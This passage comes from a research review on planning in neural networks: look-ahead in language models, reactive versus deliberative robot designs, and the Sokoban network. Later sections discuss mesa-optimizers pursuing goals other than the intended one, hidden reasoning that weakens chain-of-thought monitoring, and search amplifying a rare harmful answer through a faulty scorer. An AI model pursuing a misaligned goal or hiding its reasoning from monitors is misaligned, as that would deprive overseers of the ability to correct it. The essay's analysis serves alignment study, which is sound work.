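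When the team suppressed those features, the model often ended the line with "habit", and the words before the rhyme changed too, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line drops "like", which sets up a comparison with an animal and would not suit a habit. The model therefore used its representation of the last word when it chose earlier ones.

The team could also insert a word that didn't rhyme, such as "green", and the model would write a line ending with it. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reports that inserting a chosen word worked in 70% of 25 poems, and only when the team intervened at the newline. The team found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. Its method may have missed some, or the model may not always choose the rhyme in advance.

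### Choosing a later word and writing towards it

Maar and colleagues divide planning into forward planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use the same division but also require the representation to cause the later word to appear. They point out that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting in twos takes no planning.

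Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged the activations at the last word of many lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added 1.5 times the difference to the activations of a new line. In nearly all the models, the target rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme did without the intervention.

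That result alone doesn't require planning. A model could write most of the second line without using the rhyme, then use the first line to choose a rhyming word at the end. Changing the activations at "brick" to resemble those at "pain" would change the rhyme whether or not the model had planned it. Changes in the words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning. In one example, a line about a brick house continued with "enduring every trick", but after steering, "enduring sun and rain" became the more likely continuation.

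To test this on many lines, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the rhyming word at the end of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. If the second line had been leading up to a rhyme, the model should often find that rhyme without seeing the first line. All the models did so more often than chance. They recovered the new rhyme from lines written under steering about as reliably as they recovered the original rhyme from normal lines.

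Hanna and Ameisen studied Alibaba's Qwen-3 models and found much less backward planning in couplets. They weakened the features for the sounds of the original rhyme and strengthened those for a new rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. But when steered towards the new rhyme, the models found it about equally often after the original lines and the rewritten ones, so the rewritten lines didn't lead to it any better.

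Maar and colleagues removed the first line before this test, so any clue to the rhyme had to come from the second. Hanna and Ameisen tested completions of the original couplet, where the model could still use the first line to find a rhyme, and they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. Those conditions would make a weak influence from the words in between easier to miss. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for finding rhyme features also missed many of them, so they probably changed only part of the representation.

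The mechanisms the two studies found are easier to reconcile. In Qwen-3, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active partway through it. They direct attention back to the end of the first line and so bring information about the rhyme forward. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced much of the steering effect to two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line. Those heads affect the output only at certain positions, usually late in the second line. Both models therefore seem to use the rhyme when choosing the last few words, but there is less evidence that they plan the whole line around it.

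In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen also found features that promote a particular upcoming word. When they strengthened such features in ordinary stories, larger models more often wrote a phrase that suited the word, such as "in the night". That would be a plan only a few words long.

### Planning that appears task by task

Hanna and Ameisen found clearer backward planning in simpler sentences. A model has to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "a" or "an", and the right choice depends on the word after it, "accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Among larger models, accuracy on sentences that need "an" rose with size and passed 80% only in the 14-billion-parameter model.

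In these sentences, features for "accountant" were active before the model chose the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and making them five times as strong helped models that had previously failed. The features had little effect when the right article was "a". This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs the later noun only to override it.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested sentences such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". The verb again depended on a representation of the coming number. The model might treat "an accountant" as a single expression, which would require no planning, but it is less plausible that it had stored the whole phrase in this case. Smaller models could work out the number but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they had the information needed for the later word but did not use it to choose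 the earlier one.

The same models were less successful with Spanish articles, and they planned very little in couplets. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning abilities are "piecemeal", and that a model learns them separately for tasks that are common and important enough to its training loss. In the successful cases, a representation of the later word activates features for the words that should come before it, but the details depend on the task.

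Maar and colleagues describe planning as universal in models from 1 billion parameters upward. In their tests with articles, steering towards a noun changed the balance between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Their conclusion differs from Hanna and Ameisen's partly because the two groups use different standards. Maar and colleagues count a small shift in probability as evidence, but a model that always writes "a" would fail Hanna and Ameisen's accuracy test even if its probabilities shifted. Hanna and Ameisen also found useful planning features in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, although those models could not yet use them reliably.

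Training may also do little to encourage planning. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" as input before it predicts the next word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training might encourage more planning when models continue from their own output, as in reinforcement learning, because they would then have to choose a next word that follows the wrong article.

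### Where the rhyme has an effect

The gap Ma and Rui found between what a probe can read and what a model uses also helps explain the conflicting results on couplets. They first tested how far ahead probes could predict in ordinary text. At eight tokens, the probes did no better than guessing from word frequency. They did much better in couplets, where the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the newline, so the model does carry more information about a distant word in couplets than in ordinary text.

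In the largest models, overwriting the first line's last word in every layer changed the rhyme in most completions. Overwriting the newline in the same way had this effect in only one of them.

| Model | Rhyme changed by overwriting the last word | Rhyme changed by overwriting the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme depends on the activations at the last word before the newline in the early layers, and on those at the newline itself from around layer 30. Five attention heads carry most of the rhyme information from the last word to the newline. When Ma and Rui changed only what those heads carried, 57% of completions took the substituted rhyme, close to the 63% they got by replacing all the activations at the newline in the best single layer.

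Size can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama model is more than twice as large as the Gemma model and has no such site. The newline also isn't essential for rhyming, since the other two models can use the rhyme word directly. Ma and Rui measured only whether the final rhyme changed, so their experiment shows where Gemma stores the rhyme before starting the second line, but not whether it writes the line to fit that rhyme.

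### Early commitment in small models

Jacopin looked for the Anthropic result in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and proposed that transformers make an early choice, which attention heads carry forward and no later layer reverses. Jacopin calls this "prolepsis", from a Greek word for anticipation.

In one experiment, Gemma received a four-line poem missing only its last word. Jacopin suppressed features for words that rhyme with "about" and inserted a feature for "around" at each position in turn. Inserting the feature at the final position raised the probability of "around" from about 1 in 20 million to 46%, but inserting it anywhere else hardly changed the probability.

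The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the planning site in Claude. But the effective position comes immediately before the word the model has to produce, with no words in between that could show preparation, so the experiment shows how the model selects its next word. In a correction of July 2026, Jacopin says that the newline has no causal effect in these models and calls the effective position a commitment site.

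To test whether the choice was final, Jacopin inserted a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25 of Gemma's 26. Even at twice the strength of the original intervention, it failed to redirect the answer. This is some evidence that a late correction is difficult, though a correction the model makes itself might work differently from an inserted feature.

The evidence from factual questions is harder to interpret. Jacopin replaced Llama's activations for the subject of a question with those for another subject. This changed 22.5% of predictions when done in the first four layers and none of 596 when done in the last four. Jacopin concludes that by layer 12, the answer can no longer be changed. But attention may have copied the relevant information to the final position by then, so replacing the activations there could still change the answer.

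Jacopin also suggests that a model needs more than 16 layers to keep a choice active until the output, because rhyming words appear in Llama's middle layers and then fade. Given the correction, this is only a hypothesis, since the two models also differ in training data and design. Early commitment also cannot be a general rule for transformers, because in the chess puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, the last layers often overrode a correct move that earlier layers had ranked first.

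The four studies therefore use "planning" or related terms for different things.

| Study | What has to happen | Where it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | A hidden representation changes a later word, and the words in between make that word more likely | All 23 models, more strongly in larger ones |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation causes a later word and makes the model write words that suit it | Reliably for simple agreement in the largest model, rarely in couplets |
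| Ma and Rui | Replacing the activations at one position changes the later rhyme | At the rhyme word in most models, and at the newline only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | The model makes an early choice that later layers don't reverse | At the last token before the answer, in small models |

### Is a prepared word a plan?

Claude's representation of "rabbit" and Qwen's representation of "accountant" both count as look-ahead, because changing either one changed an earlier word. The look-ahead is short, from one word in the sentences about accountants to one line in the poem. It also seems to differ from look-ahead in the Leela chess network, since the model can represent the later word without working out every word in between.

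There is much less evidence that the models compare alternatives. When the Anthropic team suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead, so it probably had more than one candidate available. But as in the chess networks, weakening the strongest candidate can let the next one take over without any comparison. A test for comparison would need separate evaluations of the possible lines, and none of these studies has found them.

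When the team inserted "green", a word that didn't rhyme, Claude could still write a sensible line towards it. This suggests that the model doesn't reliably check its target, since a poet who compared possible endings would normally reject one that didn't rhyme. But the team forced the feature to be active, which may have overwhelmed any check that normally takes place.

The most plausible account combines a learned reflex with a little look-ahead. The sound of "grab it" and the mention of a carrot could bring up "rabbit" by association, without any search. The model could then use a learned routine to write towards that word. This would be amortized planning in a broad sense, because the model would have learned both the association and the routine from text that people planned. It could also have learned to commit to the word, but Jacopin's experiments don't establish that such a commitment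 is irreversible or lasts for a whole line.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

Preparing a word is different from writing out reasoning before answering, which uses extra test-time compute. Without written steps, the model has to fit its reasoning into the passes that process the question and produce the answer.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) studies reasoning without written steps by limiting models to brief answers, but notes that an answer of m tokens still takes m passes. Pre-caching could let the earlier passes prepare for the later ones, so good performance on such a test doesn't measure what one pass can do.

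Xu and colleagues' star-shaped graphs still provide the clearest count of the steps a model can complete without writing them down. GPT-5.4 reached seven, but this result applies to one artificial task. A model might manage more steps in familiar arithmetic or fewer in an unfamiliar puzzle, and it can skip steps altogether if it remembers the answer.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that a model can do without readable intermediate steps. They calculate upper limits on this depth for Google's Gemma 3 models from their architecture. Trained models may not use all of the available depth, so these are limits on how much unwritten reasoning is possible, not estimates of how much occurs. For tasks that require many steps in sequence, *Ceiling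 of a Task* (2026) proves that no training method can compress the reasoning into a few tokens, even if the model learns from another model's written solutions.

Within those limits, models are getting better at reasoning without written steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely tracks improvements in pretraining. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at it, and some architecture changes also help. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects further evidence that this ability correlates strongly with lower perplexity.

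Pre-caching might explain part of the correlation, since it lowers perplexity by preparing information for later words. But a model with lower perplexity also tends to have learned more facts and patterns, which would let it answer some questions in fewer steps. Researchers therefore can't tell from the correlation alone whether such models reason through more steps internally or use better shortcuts. To find out, they would need problems whose required number of steps they can control, as in the graph experiments, and models that differ mainly in perplexity.

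Changes in architecture further complicate the comparison. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers see less visible reasoning in OpenAI's Astra model than they would expect. The post by draganover cites a news report that Astra is a looped transformer. If so, Astra can use extra test-time compute before it writes a word, and its unwritten reasoning may depend as much on those extra loops as on what training has compressed into a single pass.

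## What the findings mean for the dispute between reactive and deliberative designs

The dispute between reaction and deliberation was originally about how to build robots. Until the mid-1980s, the dominant design had three parts. The first turned sensor readings into a model of the world, the second used the model to plan, and the third carried out the plan. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, calls this design sense-plan-act and describes two problems with it. Planning was slow, so the world could change before the plan was ready. And if a step of the plan had an unexpected result, the robot went on to the next step anyway. Gat writes of researchers having to chase a robot to press its emergency stop button after it made a wrong turn.

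### Robots without a central model

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides a robot's control system into layers by behaviour. The lowest layer only avoids contact with objects, the next makes the robot wander, and the third sends it towards distant places that look reachable. Each new layer replaces some of the signals in the layers below, which keep running. If a higher layer is too slow to produce a result, the lower ones still stop the robot from hitting things.

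The 1986 design allowed for planning. Brooks listed eight levels of competence for the robot. The fourth includes building a map and planning routes, and the top two involve making plans to change the world and revising them. But by 1991 Brooks was advocating robots with no reasoning system, symbols or central model, and he expected the approach to explain human intelligence too.

The most ambitious of these robots was Herbert, which collected soda cans. It kept no information for longer than three seconds, and its behaviours didn't send each other messages. The arm began to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert didn't plan paths or make maps, though it seemed to do both. It was also unreliable. Brooks described one run in which it did the whole task, while Gat writes that there is no record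 of a flawless run.

Having no memory also causes problems. Sound can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle, so the wall vanishes from a robot's sonar readings, and Gat points out that the robot would benefit from remembering that the wall was there a moment ago. Around 1990, at least three groups arrived more or less independently at a compromise in which a fast controller reacts to the sensors, a slow planner makes predictions, and a third component between them chooses which reactions to use.

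### Planners that train their own reactions

Other researchers combined the two approaches through learning. Soar, a program from the 1980s meant as a basis for general intelligence, learns by "chunking". When its rules don't determine what to do next, it solves the problem by search and stores a new rule that links the relevant features of the situation to the result. When those features come up again, Soar applies the rule instead of searching.

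*Becoming Increasingly Reactive* (Mitchell, 1990) applied a similar method to a mobile robot that looked for garbage cans in a laboratory. The control program, Theo-Agent, starts with no reactions. In one example, the sonar detects an object 41.5 inches away, and the robot's goal is to approach any object between 25 and 100 inches away. The planner works out that two 10-inch moves will bring the robot within 21.5 inches of the object. Before the robot makes the first move, the program identifies the facts that justified it and turns them into a rule. On the next cycle the rule applies, so the robot moves forward again without planning.

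In a typical run, the first plan took 34.3 seconds. A similar plan took 5.5 seconds because the program had kept many intermediate results. Choosing the same action with learned rules took 0.2 seconds. The program tested its rules one at a time, which took about 80 + 14r milliseconds for r rules, so with around 2,400 rules, choosing an action would have taken as long as making the first plan. One of Mitchell's suggestions for larger problems was a neural network with a constant response time but some loss of precision, which is close to what researchers now call amortized planning.

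Unlike a network trained on search results, however, Mitchell's rules are guaranteed to match the planner's choice, but they apply only where the same justification holds. The network can produce a good move in positions that no stored justification covers. Learning made Mitchell's robot faster but did not improve its decisions, because the rules were only as good as the planner and its model of the robot's actions. In AlphaZero's training loop, by contrast, each improvement in the network also improves the search that generates its next training data.

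Sutton's Dyna, also from 1990, plans in the background. The agent learns a model of its environment, uses the model to simulate extra experience, and updates its stored values or policy from both real and simulated steps. When it has to act, it can use what it has stored. In the maze with two doors, such an agent could find room A empty and then simulate going through the left door before it next had to choose. That would lower the door's stored value from 8.1 to 0.9 × 0 = 0, and the agent would go right. It would pass a devaluation test without looking ahead at the moment of choice, so passing the test shows that an agent used a model at some point after the change, but not when it did so.

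### Four separate claims

Calling a system reactive or deliberative can be a claim about how it was built, what it represents about the future, what it computes when it acts, or how it acquired its skill. The table lists these four properties separately for six systems. One is Toto, another robot from Brooks's laboratory, which stored landmarks as a network of small linked machines. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer activated that landmark's machine. The signal spread from landmark to landmark, adding up the distance, and determined which way the robot set off.

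| System | Construction | What it represents about the future | What it computes when it acts | Source of its skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense-plan-act robot | Separate modules in a chain | A full plan | Explicit search, then execution | Programmers |
| Herbert | Layers of simple behaviours | Nothing | Reactions | Programmers |
| Toto | Layers, with a map spread over many small machines | Distances and directions to a goal | A signal that spreads from the goal | Programmers, plus its own exploration |
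| Theo-Agent, when a rule applies | Planner plus rules | Nothing | A rule match | Its own planner |
| Leela policy network | One network with a fixed number of layers | A few later moves in some positions | Probably partial look-ahead | Results of MCTS |
| Sokoban DRC | One recurrent network | Routes for the boxes | Bounded internal search | Reward |

A system's entry in one column does not determine its entry in any other. Herbert and Theo-Agent's rules are both reactive, but a planner produced Theo-Agent's rules. Toto has no central model but represents a route to its goal. The Leela network and the DRC both lack a separate planning module, but there is good evidence of internal search only in the DRC.

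### Were reactions enough?

A supporter of reactive designs could cite the strength of searchless chess networks as evidence for their side. The robot Herbert showed that competent behaviour need not involve planning, and most of the evidence for look-ahead in chess comes from puzzles that researchers selected because a weaker network failed to solve them. Training may not need deliberation either, since Liu and Wang's Go network used no search at any stage.

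These results show that a player can be strong without explicit search, but not that it uses only reactions. The clearest evidence against pure reflexes comes from other networks, in which researchers altered the planned box routes in Sokoban and the word "accountant" in a language model.

A fixed network can plan while computing an output from its input. If defenders of reactive designs widened "reaction" to include everything such a network computes, it would no longer conflict with deliberation. Searchless chess networks are also still weaker than those with search.

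### Was planning learned after all?

The DRC is the best evidence for the opposite reading, that training produces planning even when the designers didn't build it in. The network forms alternative routes and chooses between them, which is hard to explain as stored reactions.

But Sokoban suits this mechanism unusually well, so other networks may not work the same way. In chess networks, the last layers sometimes override a correct solution, and researchers have not yet found a stage in chess networks or language models that reliably compares possible futures.

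The claim that a system learned to plan can be true but uninformative. Bush and colleagues' definition sets no minimum length for a plan, so a system that represented and evaluated one action ahead could qualify. The claim is informative for the DRC because researchers traced how it builds and rejects routes. For most language models, it's still unclear what the claim adds to saying that they sometimes prepare a later word.

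### Is there a real kind in between?

The Leela network and the people in the three-stage choice task seem to be good examples of an intermediate kind of system, since both look a short way ahead and rely on learned preferences or habits for the rest. If this kind is distinct, three properties should occur together: a short horizon, stored judgements beyond it, and no benefit from extra time once the look-ahead is complete.

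A critic could reply that "amortized planning" fits any result and so predicts nothing. The plan-until-habit formula, for instance, covers everything from habit to full planning, depending on the number of steps planned. If researchers found no future moves represented in a chess network, a defender could say that training had compressed the search completely. The defender could also explain three future moves as bounded look-ahead, and a complete search as closer imitation of the network's teacher.

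This is a fair objection to loose uses of the term. Mitchell's version was much easier to refute, since it needed only one case where a rule disagreed with the planner while the plan's original justification still held. Amortized planning describes a network's behaviour only if the network was trained on search results and afterwards does at most bounded look-ahead, so the description is false if either condition fails. The DRC meets neither condition, since it learned from reward and makes routes compete. Maia-3 fails the first, and the Leela network meets the first and probably the second.

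"Bounded" is too vague to test unless researchers state the bound in advance. For the Leela network, Cruz's results suggest a horizon of three to five moves, with traces of look-ahead at seven. If a later experiment found that the same network regularly used information about the ninth move, that estimate would be wrong, and raising it afterwards would not make the original prediction correct.

The findings also suggest that "amortized planning" may cover several mechanisms that have little in common except looking only a short way ahead. Cruz found that the heads involved vary with the type of line, and language models can represent a later word without working out the words in between. The term is useful for describing a network's history and the limits of its look-ahead, but it doesn't yet explain how the look-ahead works.

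### Is the division badly drawn?

Toto and the DRC are the best reason to give up the division between reactive and deliberative designs. Both spread signals through a map from the goal towards the present position, although the DRC also works forwards from the boxes. In both, the parts that store the map also compute the route. Brooks presented Toto as a success for robots without central representations, whereas interpretability researchers present the DRC as a network that plans. The disagreement is mostly over which of the four claims the labels refer to.

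Brooks also accepted that robots of this kind could search, but only through a small space, because their fixed circuits couldn't create and discard nodes as a search program does. That describes the DRC fairly well. The DRC fits less well into Gat's scheme, which sorts a robot's algorithms by whether they store nothing, memories of the past, or predictions of the future. The DRC stores its earlier computations, which are largely about future pushes, so it belongs in both the second and third groups.

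The distinction between reactive and deliberative designs is still useful. Explicit search can calculate from the rules in an unfamiliar position, while the smallest ChessBench network did much worse when the pieces started in shuffled positions. A search can also use extra time to examine more possibilities. Both differences depend on how much a system works out when it acts and how much it retrieves from storage.

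The distinction between reactive and deliberative seems best applied to individual decisions rather than whole systems. The DRC can solve a short corridor within its ordinary computation but needs extra steps for a long one. Leela may look ahead in a tactical position and play a familiar opening move from memory. Older hybrid robots kept reaction and planning in separate modules, so engineers could tell which module had produced an action, but in modern networks the same weights can do both.

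### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

How a network chooses its actions also matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer" for a learned system that is itself an optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective it explicitly represents. A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one used in training, in which case it could competently pursue the wrong goal.

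Taufeeque and colleagues, who use the term more loosely, conclude that the DRC shows that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. They also argue that its learned value function differs from the training reward by leaving out the penalty for each step, but that this difference is harmless.

Under the stricter definition, the DRC meets the search condition in a limited form. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. In the path channels, which store its routes, it passes positive numbers back from targets and negative ones back from obstacles, much as the value Q(s, a) carries information about later rewards back to an earlier action. But a true Q-value would fall as a route got longer, and Taufeeque and colleagues found no such penalty. The weights also favour some directions, so a preference for "down" over "right" can decide between two equally good routes.

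The network has a separate output that predicts its score, and Taufeeque and colleagues think it probably works by counting the active squares in the path channels. If so, the network has information about the length of the plan and uses it to predict the score but not to choose a route. This looks more like a procedure that usually produces good plans than a search for the highest-scoring one.

The DRC ranks alternatives, since its choice between unfinished routes depends on how close each is to completion. Its objective could be described as connecting boxes to targets, with short routes as a side effect of how the search works. This makes the DRC a borderline case under Hubinger and colleagues' definition. It is good evidence of learned search, but weaker evidence of a learned objective that can be identified separately from the search.

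### Plan and value in the same channels

In a conventional search program, the model, the goal and the search are separate pieces of code, so a programmer can edit one without changing the others. In the DRC, the same channels hold both the proposed route and the strength of the preference for it, so it can be hard to tell what an intervention has changed.

When researchers forced the numbers at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall. The edit may have changed the model, so that boxes could pass through walls, or the value, so that the wall became a desirable place for a box, and the result fits both descriptions. In a search program these would be different edits, and changing only the reward would never make the program plan an impossible push.

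The network sometimes chooses a longer route, and the reason is similarly ambiguous. Its goal may not penalize each step, or the goal may include that penalty but the network's search may be too crude to measure it. The difference matters for alignment because a better search would correct the second problem, but it would not correct the first and could make the network better at pursuing the wrong goal.

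The weights are easier to separate than the activations because different groups of weights have different functions. When Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened one group, the network planned longer routes and still pushed boxes to targets. This suggests that how far the network searches is at least partly separable from its goal. A direct test would change only the weights that detect targets, making them respond to another kind of square. If the network then found sensible routes to those squares, researchers would have changed its goal while leaving its model and search intact.

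Compressing a plan can also hide the goal behind it. Mitchell's learned rules refer only to the sensor readings under which a goal applied and the plan would work, not to the robot's goals. A designer who withdrew the goal of approaching distant objects would therefore also have to find and delete every rule that came from it, and a trained network may have no separate rules to delete.

### Are amortized systems more predictable?

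The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in a 2022 blog post that direct and amortized optimization call for different approaches to safety. With enough computation, a direct optimizer such as MCTS can depart arbitrarily far from its past behaviour, while an amortized system is limited by how far its network generalizes from the training data. The safety of a powerful direct optimizer would depend almost entirely on its reward function. With an amortized system, developers could also shape behaviour through the training data, and sudden jumps in ability would be less likely.

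Millidge suggests that more computation could make an amortized system safer. If unsafe behaviour is improbable in the data, a network that models the data more accurately should also be unlikely to produce it, so the main danger is faulty generalization. For example, suppose a user requests a textbook from 2100 that solves the alignment problem. The training data contain only people's guesses about what such a book might say, so a more accurate model would imitate those guesses better.

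The chess results support part of this argument, since the test with shuffled pieces shows that searchless networks depend on familiar positions. But limited generalization doesn't make behaviour predictable. The Leela network's bias toward safe moves makes it reject some winning sacrifices, and extra training on puzzles made it a weaker player overall. Critics of Millidge's argument make a similar point about scaling laws, which describe performance on data like the training data and may be a poor guide to performance in unfamiliar situations.

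The critics also object that almost any behaviour, including a dangerous planner's, can be described as modelling a distribution. The network's safety then depends on its training data, which a search may have produced. Even a network limited by its data can therefore move far from its original behaviour over many rounds of a training loop like AlphaZero's. Checking all the data for unwanted strategies might be as hard as checking the search.

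Suppose that a language model gives a certain harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, and that a faulty scoring program rates this answer above all others. If the developer generates one answer per question, the harmful one appears 0.1% of the time. If the developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, it appears in

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

of cases. If the developer then trains the model on the selected answers, about 63% of the new training examples are harmful, and the model will learn to give that answer in a single attempt. The search made a rare behaviour common, and amortization then stored it in the network.

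Millidge classes model-free reinforcement learning as amortized, but this method produced the DRC, a network that searches. Millidge allows for this possibility in a postscript on mesa-optimizers, but expects powerful ones to be difficult to learn because a forward pass has a fixed length. The DRC is recurrent, so it doesn't contradict that expectation, but it does show that the training method alone can't establish which safety argument applies. The DRC also succeeded on a much larger board without any new training data, though only because researchers understood the network well enough to edit its weights.

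A direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily from its past behaviour only if its set of possible actions is much more open than a chess engine's. However long a chess engine searches, it can choose only legal moves, and its choices depend on its evaluation and its model of the game. Millidge expects advanced systems to combine direct and amortized optimization, relying mostly on the latter, but is very uncertain about this.

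The argument is most convincing when applied to systems that get more computation after testing. A network that always uses one fixed pass gives the same output for the same input however much time is available, but a program that adds a search around that network may choose differently as the search gets longer. Tests with a short search can therefore miss actions that a longer one would find.
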